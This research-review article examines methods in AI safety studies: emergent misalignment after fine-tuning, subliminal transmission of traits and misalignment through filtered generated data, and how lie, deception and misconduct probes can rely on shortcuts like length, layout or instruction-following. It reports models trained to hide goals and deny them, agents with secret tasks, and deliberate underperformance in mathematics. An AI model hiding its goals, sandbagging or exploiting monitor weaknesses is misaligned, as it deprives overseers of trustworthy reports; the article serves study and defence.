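Some researchers doubt that harmful content should be central to explanations of emergent misalignment. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on harmless but odd preferences, such as unpopular tastes in art and music. On the eight standard questions, 54 of 918 coherent answers, or 5.9%, were misaligned. With a dataset of crude toilet-related preferences, the rate was 4.5%. The paper compares these rates with 4.0% in another study that used explicitly bad code.

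The comparison spans different studies, so it can't show that odd tastes and bad code are equally harmful. The first model also gave 282 incoherent answers out of 1,200, so general disruption may have contributed to the result. But if training on harmless preferences can make a few per cent of answers misaligned, a similar rate after training on a harmful dataset is weak evidence that the harm was responsible.

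Format can also have a large effect. Wang and colleagues attributed the gap between advice and insecure code to how they had generated the advice. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested the role of format by rewriting datasets while keeping their content. For example, the question "What kind of music do you like?" became a request for a function that returns a favourite kind of music. The answer, a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, became code that returns that answer verbatim. They also rewrote insecure code as advice.

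Changing the format reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. The paper attributes this to advice resembling the test questions more closely than code does, and so affecting the answers more. But misalignment also fell when code became advice, which this explanation wouldn't predict. Rewriting may have weakened the datasets, for instance by making the answers less natural. Either way, researchers who compare harmful advice with harmful code need to match the format before they attribute a difference to the subject.

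Li and colleagues argue that misalignment spreads to prompts that resemble the training data, as any learned behaviour might. They took 822 real user prompts that left room for a malicious answer and measured each one's distance from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. They then fine-tuned the model and had a judge score its answers for malice. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, distance had an average rank correlation of −0.73 with malice, so closer prompts generally received more malicious answers. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was close to zero.

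For the advice datasets, part of this pattern may come from how open-ended the prompts were, since open-ended prompts also tended to lie closer to the training data. The insecure code dataset didn't have this problem. The judge's scores were only moderately reliable (their rank correlation with human scores was 0.60), but random judging errors would tend to weaken the pattern rather than create it.

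Li and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned models with the original models instructed to be evil. The instructed models showed almost no correlation on average (−0.08), which they treat as evidence that emergent misalignment is not a general evil persona. But the correlation was −0.66 for OLMo and +0.69 for Gemma, so the instructed models showed no consistent pattern to compare with the fine-tuned ones. The distance results are also compatible with a persona that becomes stronger on prompts similar to those on which the model learned it.

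They also compared how fine-tuning on different datasets changed OLMo's activations. Medical and financial advice changed them in similar directions (cosine similarity 0.77), while the directions for medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical-advice direction from the medical model reduced its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction instead raised it to 15.3%. Several advice datasets may therefore produce similar results because they share a format, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a common cause than agreement between datasets in different formats.

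Models can also learn from details of their training data that nobody intended to teach. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced odd behaviour in the open assistant Tülu 3 to such details. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in its training data, 85% of them in a single coding dataset, and the model sometimes answers formally worded requests with unrequested code. The data also happens to link mathematical typesetting to a Python tool that the model can't use. When the researchers added typesetting commands to ordinary problems, the model relied on the tool 50% more often, and its accuracy fell.

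About 250 of Tülu 3's training examples reject false claims about inventions, such as a question's assumption that James Watt invented the aeroplane. The model learned to reject true claims in the same form, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Training with fewer of these examples, or adding questions with true claims and correct answers, reduced the mistake, which confirmed that the examples were a cause.

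Researchers can use the same method to look for generator artefacts in a harmful dataset. If OpenAI's wrong answers tend to be reassuring, as in the dashboard example, they could add questions for which a reassuring answer is correct and see whether misalignment falls. Correct answers of any kind might reduce it, so Murray and colleagues' method would need a further control here that adds the same number of correct but cautious answers. If the reassuring answers reduce misalignment more than the cautious ones, the trained model was probably learning from the tone as well as the errors.

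## Traits that pass from the generator through harmless-looking data

Subliminal learning is harder to catch than a reassuring tone, because a model acquires a trait from the generator through data that doesn't mention the trait. Cloud and colleagues described the effect in July 2025, in the study that became *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. When researchers build harmful datasets, a misaligned generator could pass on its misalignment through the answers they use as harmless controls.

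### The number-sequence experiment

Cloud and colleagues instructed a model to love owls, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any completion that wasn't a plain list in the requested format and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest, without the instruction. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the new model chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. As a control, Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned another copy on numbers generated without the instruction.

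In a more worrying version, the generator was a model fine-tuned to be broadly misaligned. Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with negative associations, which had been common in a similar experiment by Betley and colleagues with an "evil" generator. Models trained on the remaining numbers still became misaligned. Training on code or written-out reasoning from misaligned models had the same effect.

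Because the fine-tuning service used for the main experiments no longer exists, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the animal experiment on open models in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. For each preference, the generator wrote 30,000 lists, and they trained on 10,000 that passed the filter. The original result broadly held for Qwen2.5-7B. The model also acquired preferences for politicians, naming Donald Trump in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. A simple classifier could barely distinguish lists written with a preference from control lists, with an AUROC of 0.53.

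The effect was weaker in Gemma 3 4B and almost absent in Ministral 8B. Qwen became less likely to name elephants after training on lists from a model that favored them. Training on the animal lists also reduced Qwen's share of valid answers from 99% to about half, so it disrupted more than the model's preferences.

### Why a shared starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues also gave a theoretical argument. Training a model to have some trait changes its weights, and the new weights slightly alter its output on everything, including lists of numbers. If a second model starts from the weights the first had before this training, imitating that output tends to change the second model's weights in a similar direction.

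A simple model multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight and adds the results. Two copies start with weights (1, 1), and training changes one copy's weights to (3, 2). For the input (1, 1), the changed copy outputs 5 and the other outputs 2. One small training step to narrow this gap might move the second copy's weights to (1.3, 1.3). Its output for a different input, (1, 0), then rises from 1 to 1.3, closer to the changed copy's 3. If the second copy had started at (5, −2), the same kind of step would have raised its output for (1, 0) from 5 to 5.2, further from 3.

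In general, let Δ be the difference between the generator's weights and the shared starting weights, and let J be the matrix of how much each output changes with each weight. If Δ is small, the models' outputs differ by about JΔ. A training step of size η that reduces half the squared difference changes the trained model's weights by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this change and Δ is

Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|²,

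which is never negative. The step therefore can't push the trained model in the opposite direction to the generator's training, although some individual answers may still move away from the generator's.

Real fine-tuning takes many steps, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the argument guarantees nothing once the models are far from their shared start. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested longer training on a small network for recognising handwritten digits. The network has extra outputs with no assigned meaning, and a model trained only to match the generator's extra outputs still learns to recognise digits. Kitkana and Arora found that the overlap stayed weakly positive throughout training and contributed to this learning.

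### The steering-vector account

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives a more specific explanation for language models. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Blank and colleagues averaged the difference between a model's activations with and without an instruction such as "You love cats", and found that this one vector captured most of the instruction's effect.

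When they removed the vector's effect while the instructed model wrote its numbers, the numbers passed on almost none of the preference. When they added the vector without giving the instruction, the numbers passed on the preference. The trained model's activations had shifted in a direction similar to the vector's, and undoing that shift removed more than half of its new preference.

This account helps predict which traits will spread. Across 16 animals, the preferences Qwen acquired were mostly those the vector could also produce directly (correlation 0.75). It also explains why traits rarely pass between unrelated models. Adding a vector has some effects related to its meaning, such as more mentions of cats, and others that are specific to the model. Filtering removes the first kind from the data, leaving only the second, which doesn't influence a different model.

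The vector didn't account for the whole effect, and Blank and colleagues mainly studied generators that followed an instruction, though that is a common way to make harmful data. In OpenAI's study, for example, GPT-4o wrote bad advice by following an instruction that the researchers left out of the training data. The trained model was also GPT-4o, so the omitted instruction may still have influenced it.

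Researchers disagree about when the effect occurs. Blank and colleagues found it only with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which restricts training to a small number of directions in each weight matrix, and only with optimisers that adjust the step size for each weight. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) found that neither is necessary if there are enough different examples. The method still matters greatly with smaller datasets. After training on the same 25,800 lists from a cat-loving generator, a fully fine-tuned model named cats as its favourite 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a model trained with the most restrictive form of LoRA. A dataset that seems safe in one laboratory's training set-up can therefore pass on a trait in another's.

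### What a misaligned generator does to a control

Some helpful-only models are misaligned, so a study that uses one to write training data for a related model could pass on the misalignment even when the data looks harmless. Suppose the related model gives misaligned answers 1% of the time before training and 20% of the time after training on harmful answers from the misaligned generator. Suppose also that training on harmless answers instead gives a rate of 6% if the same generator wrote them and 1% if an ordinary model did.

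The harm appears to add 19 points when compared with the ordinary model's control, and 14 when compared with the same generator's control. The 14 is the better estimate if the two influences simply add up. The other 5 points came from the generator, but a researcher who saw only the 6% might blame the subject matter or fine-tuning itself. Using this generator's harmless-looking answers to dilute a harmful dataset would also be a mistake, because they would add misalignment of their own.

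Having one model write both datasets doesn't fully solve this. If the model is instructed to be harmful when it writes the harmful answers but not when it writes the controls, any hidden influence of that instruction will be present only in the harmful data.

Gisler and colleagues suggest testing the generator directly for unwanted traits, which is sensible but may not be enough. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) gave small models a preference for bears by training them on documents. When the statements about bears came at the start of each document instead of the end, the models' preference was about as strong, but they passed on much less of it. Two generators with the same score on a misalignment test might likewise pass on different amounts of misalignment.

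### Separating the teacher from the data

Askin and colleagues tested how much misalignment could pass through filtered answers. They fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B on harmful medical or sports data, then had these copies answer 240 general prompts five times each. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to keep only answers that scored at least 60 out of 100 for both alignment and coherence, then trained the original Llama on those answers.

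The experiment compared ordinary fine-tuning with distillation. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model trains only on the text. If an answer contains "see a doctor", the model learns to make "doctor" more probable after "see a". In distillation, a second model, called the teacher, also supplies its probability for every possible next token, and the trained model learns to match these probabilities. The teacher might give "doctor" 60% and "friend" 25%, for example. The table shows the average share of misaligned answers on medical and sports tests.

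| Training method | Answers to general prompts | Answers to mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Distillation | 71.5% | 31.8% |

The unmodified Llama scored 6.7% and the misaligned copies scored 83.3%. The mathematics answers had a weaker effect than the general ones, even though the researchers started with 7,500 mathematics answers and only 1,200 general ones.

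The 57.6% probably overstates how much misalignment passed through harmless-looking answers. An answer can score 60, well above the cut-off for misalignment, and still be somewhat reckless, and the general prompts included many requests for advice. Mathematics solutions leave less room for visible harm, so the rise to 25.6% is better evidence of a hidden influence. The averages also cover only four of the 12 combinations of subject and task. Over all 12, fine-tuning on answers to the general prompts gave 29.8%, compared with 52.1% for the misaligned copies. Fine-tuning on answers from an aligned model restored misaligned models to near their original state, so the prompts alone did not cause the misalignment.

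Distillation also let Askin and colleagues use one model as the teacher and another to write the text. In one experiment, they used two misaligned versions of Qwen3-14B, one trained on harmful medical tutoring and the other on harmful sports summaries. All the text responded to the same general prompts.

| Teacher | Writer of the text | Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | Medical advice | Finance tutoring |
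|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tutor | Medical tutor | 65.2% | 25.8% | 74.8% | 45.2% |
| Medical tutor | Sports summariser | 61.5% | 26.5% | 76.0% | 42.8% |
| Sports summariser | Medical tutor | 5.0% | 19.5% | 20.8% | 5.8% |
| Sports summariser | Sports summariser | 8.5% | 24.5% | 22.2% | 10.5% |

Askin and colleagues conclude that the teacher determines where misalignment spreads and the data determines how much of it passes on. Changing the teacher greatly changed the kinds of test on which the trained model misbehaved, but changing the writer made little difference. The amount of misalignment differed between mathematics and general prompts.

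This conclusion doesn't carry over to studies that only fine-tune on text, because they have no separate teacher. The generator can influence the trained model only through what it writes, so changing the generator changes the data as well. Fine-tuning and distillation can even have opposite effects with the same text. In another experiment, Askin and colleagues took 800 of the harmful examples that had made Llama misaligned through fine-tuning and reused them for distillation, with an aligned teacher supplying the probabilities. Misalignment fell from 75.3% to 3.3%.

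### Paraphrases

Numbers are unusual training data, so Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary sentences. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it write many paraphrases of 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes work. A judge removed paraphrases that changed the meaning, and a word filter removed references to the animal. They then trained another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases.

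The new model chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often, and eagles 11.1 points more often, than a model trained on paraphrases written without the instruction. The increases for elephants and wolves were under 3 points, and the increase for owls was not statistically significant. The meaning of the sentences made little difference. When a dolphin-loving model paraphrased insults about dolphins, the preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points.

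*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites evidence that paraphrasing destroys the signal, which seems to contradict Gisler and colleagues' result. But they say this evidence comes from an experiment that reworded the prompts, which reduced the effect because the trained model saw different prompts from the generator. They kept the prompts the same in their own experiment. Their result suggests that having a misaligned model tidy up harmless answers could add a hidden influence.

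Shuffling numbers can also destroy the signal. But when Tang and colleagues replaced the generator's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, 40–92% of the effect remained in small Pythia models and 5–36% in OLMo models. Scrambling the data is therefore not a reliable way to clean it.

### Transfer between families

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* also argues that the generator and the trained model must start from the same weights for traits to pass between them. Later results show that a shared start makes a large difference but isn't required. Feng and colleagues instructed Qwen2.5-7B to love cats and had it write a million lists of numbers. Another copy of Qwen trained on these lists named cats in 57–80% of answers, depending on the LoRA settings. Llama 3.1 8B trained on the same lists named cats in a few per cent of answers, up from none in 1,000 before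 training.

Tang and colleagues made many more comparisons, using small models that hadn't been trained as assistants. They counted the runs in which the trained model favoured the target animal more than every control model did. When the generator and the trained model were the same Pythia model, 97% of runs met this standard, and the animal's probability rose by a median of 35.3 percentage points in those runs. When one was Pythia and the other was OLMo, 14% of runs met it, with a median rise of 2.5 points. These preferences were harmless, so the figures don't show how much misalignment would pass between larger assistants.

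Traits pass between model families more easily through ordinary language, because the text can retain faint traces of them. In the 2025 blog post *Subliminal learning across models*, researchers instructed Gemma 3 12B to convey a love of Catholicism, New York, Stalin or some other subject while answering everyday questions. They removed direct references with about a hundred word patterns per subject, then had GPT-5-mini rate each answer three times and discarded any answer it flagged even once. Models from the Qwen and OLMo families still acquired the preferences, about as strongly as Gemma did, though some trained on the Stalin answers came to prefer Lenin to Stalin.

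The post acknowledges that this isn't strictly subliminal. The New York answers, for example, kept recommending public transport as a solution to climate change. Feng and colleagues examined a related Catholicism dataset and found words such as "grace" and "reverence" in about one example in 200. When they regenerated the data and filtered it with Gemini 3.5 Flash instead of the original judge, models trained on it named Catholicism about half as often. Better filtering can evidently remove some of this influence, but it is less likely to help with number lists, where nobody has found such traces.

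### Three tests for a harmful-data study

These findings suggest three ways to check whether a result comes from the harm or from a hidden influence of the generator.

| Test | If the trained model becomes misaligned | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Train on harmless data that the generator wrote in its harmful state | The generator passes on misalignment without harmful content, so the harm may explain only part of the main result | A hidden influence probably explains little of the main result |
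| Use harmful data from a generator in another family | The result doesn't depend on a signal peculiar to the first generator | There may have been such a signal, or the new data may be milder or less convincing |
| Train a model from another family on the original harmful data | The cause is something that unrelated models can also learn, such as the harm or a visible habit of style | The signal may work only in related models, or the new model may be hard to misalign |

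In the harmless-data test, a model in a "harmful state" keeps any instruction used to produce the harm while it writes the harmless data. For example, a model instructed to give bad advice could write lists of numbers, and an uninstructed copy could write lists for comparison. OpenAI's correct-answer controls don't test this, because GPT-4o wrote them without the harmful instruction. Betley and colleagues' "evil" numbers come closer, but many had visible associations.

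Researchers should also have the generator write harmless answers to the study's own prompts, since answers to general prompts passed on more misalignment than mathematics did. If only those answers cause misalignment, slightly harmful advice may have got through the filter. If the numbers also cause it, a hidden influence is more likely. A negative result means little unless the test uses the same training method and as many different examples as the main experiment.

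Vetter and colleagues' results with Claude's advice already show that emergent misalignment doesn't require a related generator, but a related one might still increase it. To measure such an increase, researchers can combine the two cross-family tests. Suppose generators from families A and B each write a harmful dataset, and a model from each family trains on both. These rates of misalignment are invented:

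| | Trained model A | Trained model B |
|---|---|---|
| Generator A | 30% | 18% |
| Generator B | 20% | 22% |

The average is 26% when the families match and 19% when they differ. Each generator and each model counts equally in both averages, so the 7-point gap isn't due to one generator writing worse advice or one model being easier to misalign. The gap could still arise because models learn more readily from text that resembles their own. The harmless-data test helps separate the explanations, since easier learning alone wouldn't make a model misaligned after training on lists of numbers.

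## Whether detectors learn the harm or the signs of generated text

Harmful and harmless examples usually also differ in visible ways, which is a particular problem for detectors. The harmful answers might be longer, more confident or laid out differently. A probe is trained to separate the two sets, and nothing in training favours weights that respond to harm over weights that respond to length. A model's activations contain information about length, tone and format as well as meaning, so a probe can use any of these.

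### How a length rule gets a high score

Researchers usually judge a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random harmful example above a random harmless one. They calculate it by comparing every possible pair and counting ties as half:

AUROC = (pairs ranked correctly + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs.

A value below 0.5, the score for guessing, means that the detector tends to rank the examples the wrong way round.

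Take an invented dataset of ten answers and a detector that only counts words, giving longer answers higher scores.

| | Length of each answer in words |
|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 90, 115, 120, 140, 150 |
| Harmless answers | 50, 60, 75, 100, 110 |

There are 25 ways to pair a harmful answer with a harmless one. The four longest harmful answers each score higher than all five harmless ones, which gives 20 correct pairs, and the 90-word harmful answer scores higher than three, which gives 3 more. The AUROC is therefore 23/25, or 0.92, although the detector measures only length. If the harmless answers had the same five lengths as the harmful ones, the detector would get 10 pairs right, 10 wrong and 5 tied, for an AUROC of 0.5.

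New examples from the same generator wouldn't expose the problem, because they would have the same difference in length. The detector would fail only on data in which length and harm are no longer correlated.

### Word counts that rival a probe

Some datasets for detecting malicious requests are almost this easy. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on malicious requests from collections such as AdvBench and harmless requests from others, such as the instruction dataset Alpaca. On new requests from the same collections, the probes were right more than 98% of the time. Naive Bayes classifiers, which add up evidence from words and short word sequences without using a language model, were right 84–100% of the time, and usually more than 95%.

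The probes did much worse on collections they hadn't been trained on. Across seven models, they detected at most 43% of the malicious requests in AdvBench and HarmBench, and in one case none. These figures depend on a fixed threshold, so a probe might still have ranked malicious requests above harmless ones while scoring most of them below the threshold. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it would have shown whether the ranking was also bad.

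To find out what the probes relied on, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in malicious requests but keep the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes correctly classified only 8–37% of these cleaned requests as harmless. When GPT-4o also reworded the cleaned requests, accuracy rose to 83–100%, so the original phrasing had evidently misled the probes. Alarming words also misled them. They flagged 40–80% of harmless questions that contained such words, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program).

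When Wang, Wei and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether requests were harmful, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time on each of four datasets. Using a different layer or type of classifier didn't fix the probes.

The training data probably explains much of this failure. The malicious and harmless requests came from separate collections, and none of the harmless examples were phrased like malicious ones. Training on such data doesn't favor meaning over phrasing, so the results don't show that a probe trained on better data would fail in the same way.

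### Separating layout from purpose

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested what happens when the training data includes the missing combinations. The study's probes detect whether a prompt comes from a test of the model or from ordinary use. Tests often have a rigid layout, such as multiple choice, so a probe could learn to recognise the layout instead.

Length was another possible shortcut, since the test questions had a median of 248 characters and the user requests 113. Devbunova divided the test questions into 30 length bands and sampled the same number of user requests from each band, leaving 1,076 prompts of each kind. She then used DeepSeek-V3 to rewrite some of the user requests in a test layout, and used the opening lines of dialogues from a conversational benchmark as test prompts with a casual layout.

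The table shows how often two probes on Llama 3.1 8B classified each kind of prompt as a test.

| Prompt | Probe trained on formal tests and casual requests | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Test, formal layout | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test, casual layout | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User request, casual layout | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User request, formal layout | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe had learned the test layout rather than the tone. It almost never misclassified user requests that were rewritten in academic language but lacked that layout.

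The second probe did much better, but it may have learned to recognise the four sources of text rather than the purpose of a prompt. Its training and test examples came from the same collections. When Devbunova tried it on AdvBench and HarmBench, it classified every prompt as ordinary use, although both are also tests. Balancing layout removed one shortcut, but a fair trial of the second probe would need casual test prompts from a source it hadn't been trained on.

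### Lie detectors that respond to obedience

Lie detectors can learn a less obvious shortcut, which is to detect the instruction to lie instead of the lie itself. Researchers often create lies by instructing a model to be dishonest, so in the resulting data the instruction predicts the label as well as the lie does.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested probes from eight earlier set-ups on models playing characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently said as an ordinary assistant. This avoids the question of what the model believes while playing a part, but it also means that some of the "lies" are open role-play. One of the researchers checked the questions and answers by hand, and the final dataset had 8,916 answers from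 three models.

On Llama 3.3 70B, most of the probes had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94. But all the true answers came from the ordinary assistant and all the false ones from a character, so a probe could succeed by detecting the character's instructions. The researchers therefore placed both the true and the false answers after the same character's instructions. The AUROC of a probe that reads the model's reply to "Did you lie?" then fell from 0.901 to 0.328. That of another probe, trained on true statements that followed instructions to be honest or dishonest, fell from 0.862 to 0.438, while the scores of two others hardly changed.

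The researchers suspected that some probes were detecting whether an answer complied with instructions. To test this, they asked arithmetic questions and told the model to put its answer in square brackets. The correct answer appeared in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets, so only the wrong answer followed the instruction. All but one of the earlier probes tended to rate the wrong answer as more truthful, with AUROCs between 0.03 and 0.39. The exception tended to rate false answers as more truthful on several of the other tests, so its high score here isn't reassuring.

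One of the worst results, 0.032, came from a probe trained on DolusChat, a large set of paired true and false answers. The same probe's performance had barely changed in the shared-character test, where its AUROC was 0.901. Passing one test for shortcuts is therefore weak evidence that a probe will pass another.

von Klinski and colleagues then trained their own probe on simple facts, including cases in which the instructions demanded the wrong answer. Its AUROC was 0.976 in the shared-character test. It also had perfect scores on the bracket test and two similar ones, which is less impressive because they had designed its training data to remove those shortcuts. The characters weren't in the training data, so that result is better evidence of a real improvement. Other shortcuts probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on the three tests for specific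 shortcuts but scored only 0.171 with the shared characters.

Deception probes can also flag text that only looks deceptive. *Position* describes stress tests in which a model was openly sarcastic, played a game of giving only wrong answers, or translated someone else's deceptive line. The model wasn't trying to fool anyone, but published probes often flagged it as deceptive.

### Training on text the monitored model didn't write

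Most detector datasets are off-policy, meaning that another model or a person wrote the text the monitored model processes. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* that the monitored model isn't choosing to lie when it processes this text, so its activations may differ from those when it does lie. The writing can also differ from the model's own. For example, the answers in DolusChat are shorter and terser than the ones the paper's models produced.

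To get closer to the models' own behaviour, they asked each model to write a true and a false answer to the same prompt and had a judge check both. This worked for about 90% of the prompts. They acknowledge that the data isn't strictly on-policy, because the models lied on request.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested detectors on a different dataset from the one used to train them. The detectors were meant to choose which answers an expensive reviewer should check during a model's training. The researchers set thresholds to catch a chosen share of the lies, up to 99%. When the detectors' training and test data differed, false alarms could rise to impractical levels. The researchers conclude that a detector's training data has to cover the kinds of text it will be used on.

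*Telling FIBS* provides evidence that off-policy data can work if it is large and varied enough. The dataset combines 28 groups of examples. For almost every model the researchers tested, all of the examples came from other models or people. The researchers used equal numbers of lies and honest statements, controlled for length and the number of messages, and limited each group to 8,000 examples. Where they collected lies from models under pressure, they added off-policy examples so that a probe couldn't use the source of the text to tell lies from honest statements.

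Many of the examples end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" The label then depends on both the first answer and the reply.

| | Reply is "Yes" | Reply is "No" |
|---|---|---|
| First answer was accurate | Honest | Lie |
| First answer was inaccurate | Lie | Honest |

If all four combinations are equally common, neither the first answer alone nor the reply alone predicts the label. A probe that has learned only the style of inaccurate answers would therefore do no better than guessing.

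The researchers used the same idea in testing. They added a question about misconduct after each of an AI agent's actions, scored the transcript once with "Yes" as the reply and once with "No", and took the difference. The two versions are otherwise identical, so any effect of the transcript's length or tone should largely cancel out.

On simulated office and programming tasks in which some agents had a secret second task, the strongest probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 in two collections of tests. The best text-based monitors, which were given the agents' actions but not their reasoning, reached 0.977 and 0.976. The agents had instructions to pursue the secret task, so a probe might have detected the instructions rather than the misconduct. The researchers therefore counted the actions an agent took before it began the secret task as harmless, so that a probe that responded only to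 the instructions would raise false alarms. But agents following instructions to misbehave may still differ from agents that misbehave on their own.

A stricter test used models that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. When two models deny having the same goal, one can be lying and the other telling the truth, and a detector can't tell which from the text alone. In one such comparison, a probe had an AUROC of 0.995. The researchers also compared each of eight trained models' denials of its own goal with its denials of goals it didn't have. AUROC was 0.90 or higher for five models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two that assumed the user's gender, and 0.63 for one trained to underperform in mathematics. The researchers suspect that the last model didn't believe it had the goal in that setting. When the conversation included an example of it underperforming, AUROC rose to 0.93.

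Seven of these models came from the study by Cooney and colleagues, whose activation-based detectors did only slightly better than guessing on such models. The larger dataset may explain the improvement, but the follow-up question probably also helped. Comparing the model's probabilities for the two possible replies to that question, without a probe, gave a median AUROC of 0.913, while one of the best types of probe reached 0.908.

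### When generated training data works

McKenzie and colleagues trained a probe to detect high-stakes conversations, using examples generated by GPT-4o. It had a mean AUROC of 0.916 on six test datasets, five of them drawn from people's writing. A classifier using word statistics did far worse on the same tests, so the probe must have learned more than a list of alarming words.

The way they generated the data probably helped. GPT-4o wrote the high-stakes and low-stakes examples in pairs, with instructions to make the two in each pair as similar as possible. The dataset covered four languages and lengths from about 20 to 200 words, and probes trained on one language, length, tone or style worked well on the others. In the study of malicious requests, by contrast, the two classes came from unrelated collections. Whether a dataset gives the detector a shortcut may matter more than whether a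 model or a person wrote it. High-stakes situations are also easier to recognise from the text than lies, which depend on what the model believes.

The 0.916 may still overstate the probe's performance. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, so a probe could score well by learning GPT-4o's criteria for high stakes. This is less worrying because people who checked samples mostly agreed with the labels. The researchers also removed conversations that GPT-4o rated ambiguous, which would have been the hardest to classify. The probe still relied on particular words in some cases. It rated a question about taking a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but not after the researchers removed the word "emergency".

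A high AUROC doesn't guarantee good performance at a useful threshold either. This probe missed more than half of the high-stakes conversations at a 1% false alarm rate. Such a probe is more useful as a first filter that sends uncertain cases to a stronger monitor, because a false alarm then only adds some computation.

Generated examples can also supplement a few real ones. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) used spam as a stand-in for rare misbehaviour. They started with 1 to 10 real spam emails and had GPT-4o-mini write more. Adding one generated email for each real one raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.026, and the share of spam they caught at a 1% false alarm rate by 10.4 percentage points. This helped about as much as doubling the number of real spam emails.

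Expanding the set to 10 or 20 times its original size made the probes worse on average, especially when there were very few real emails. Tyagi and Heimersheim noticed that some of the generated emails were very similar, and they suggest that the probes were learning GPT-4o-mini's style. That style was reliable evidence of spam during training, because every generated email was spam and every harmless email was real, but it was useless in the test, which contained only real emails. Generating some harmless emails as well would make the style a weaker sign of spam.

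Real harmless examples, which are usually plentiful, helped too. With 1 to 10 spam emails, training on 1,750 harmless emails instead of only as many as there were spam emails raised AUROC by an average of 0.045. The gain didn't clearly carry over to spam text messages. Extra harmless examples also helped in a test of honesty, but the researchers tried generated examples only on spam, a much simpler concept than deception.

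### Checks on a detector

The easiest check is a word-count baseline, a simple classifier trained on the words in the same examples and compared with the probe. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports one for sycophantic answers. On Gemma 3 12B, the baseline's AUROCs were 0.97 for factual questions and 0.91 for opinions, only 0.01–0.03 below the activation probe's. On Llama 3.1 8B, they were 0.88 and 0.84, which was 0.03–0.08 below the probe's.

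If a word-count baseline performs well, the words in the dataset predict the label, but the probe may not be using them. Poor baseline performance doesn't rule out a shortcut either, because the probe could be detecting something that word counts miss, such as whether an answer obeyed an instruction. The comparison is most informative on new data from a different source. If the baseline's performance drops sharply there and the probe's doesn't, as happened with high-stakes conversations, the probe has learned something beyond the vocabulary.

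Matching length and format across classes removes some shortcuts before training. Researchers can give both classes the same layout and sample them from the same length bands, as Devbunova did, or generate them in pairs. They should then check that length alone predicts the class with an AUROC near 0.5. However, a probe trained on matched data can still fail on lengths outside its training data. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks did poorly on long prompts when trained on short ones.

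Part of the reason is that averaging a probe's scores over a long prompt dilutes the scores of the harmful tokens. If 20 harmful tokens each score 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.2 in a 100-token prompt but 0.002 in a 10,000-token one. Kramár and colleagues got better results on long prompts by using the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average. They still needed varied training data for the probe to handle other changes, such as conversations with several turns.

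One way to test whether a detector depends on one model's writing habits is to evaluate it on a generator left out of training. Suppose three generators, A, B and C, each write harmful and harmless examples. Researchers train the detector on A and B, test it on C, and then repeat this with A and B each held out in turn. A large drop in performance on the held-out generator suggests that the detector relies on the other generators' habits. The held-out generator may also have written subtler harm, so researchers should compare the severity of the examples. A small drop is only moderately reassuring, because chat models share some habits. Testing on human writing would be stricter.

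If the existing training data has harmful examples from A and harmless ones from B, researchers can reverse the authors in the test:

| | Harmful examples | Harmless examples |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Generator A | Generator B |
| Reversed test | Generator B | Generator A |

A detector that responds only to harm should do about as well as before. One that responds only to authorship will rank nearly every pair in the wrong order, giving an AUROC close to 0. This test is worth running whenever one model wrote most of the harmful text because the other model refused to write it.

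The most direct check is to test the detector on a small set of the monitored model's own behaviour, collected in the setting where the detector will operate and kept out of training. The set should include harmless cases that look suspicious, such as sarcasm or role-play. For deception, people also need to check that the statements treated as lies are actually lies.

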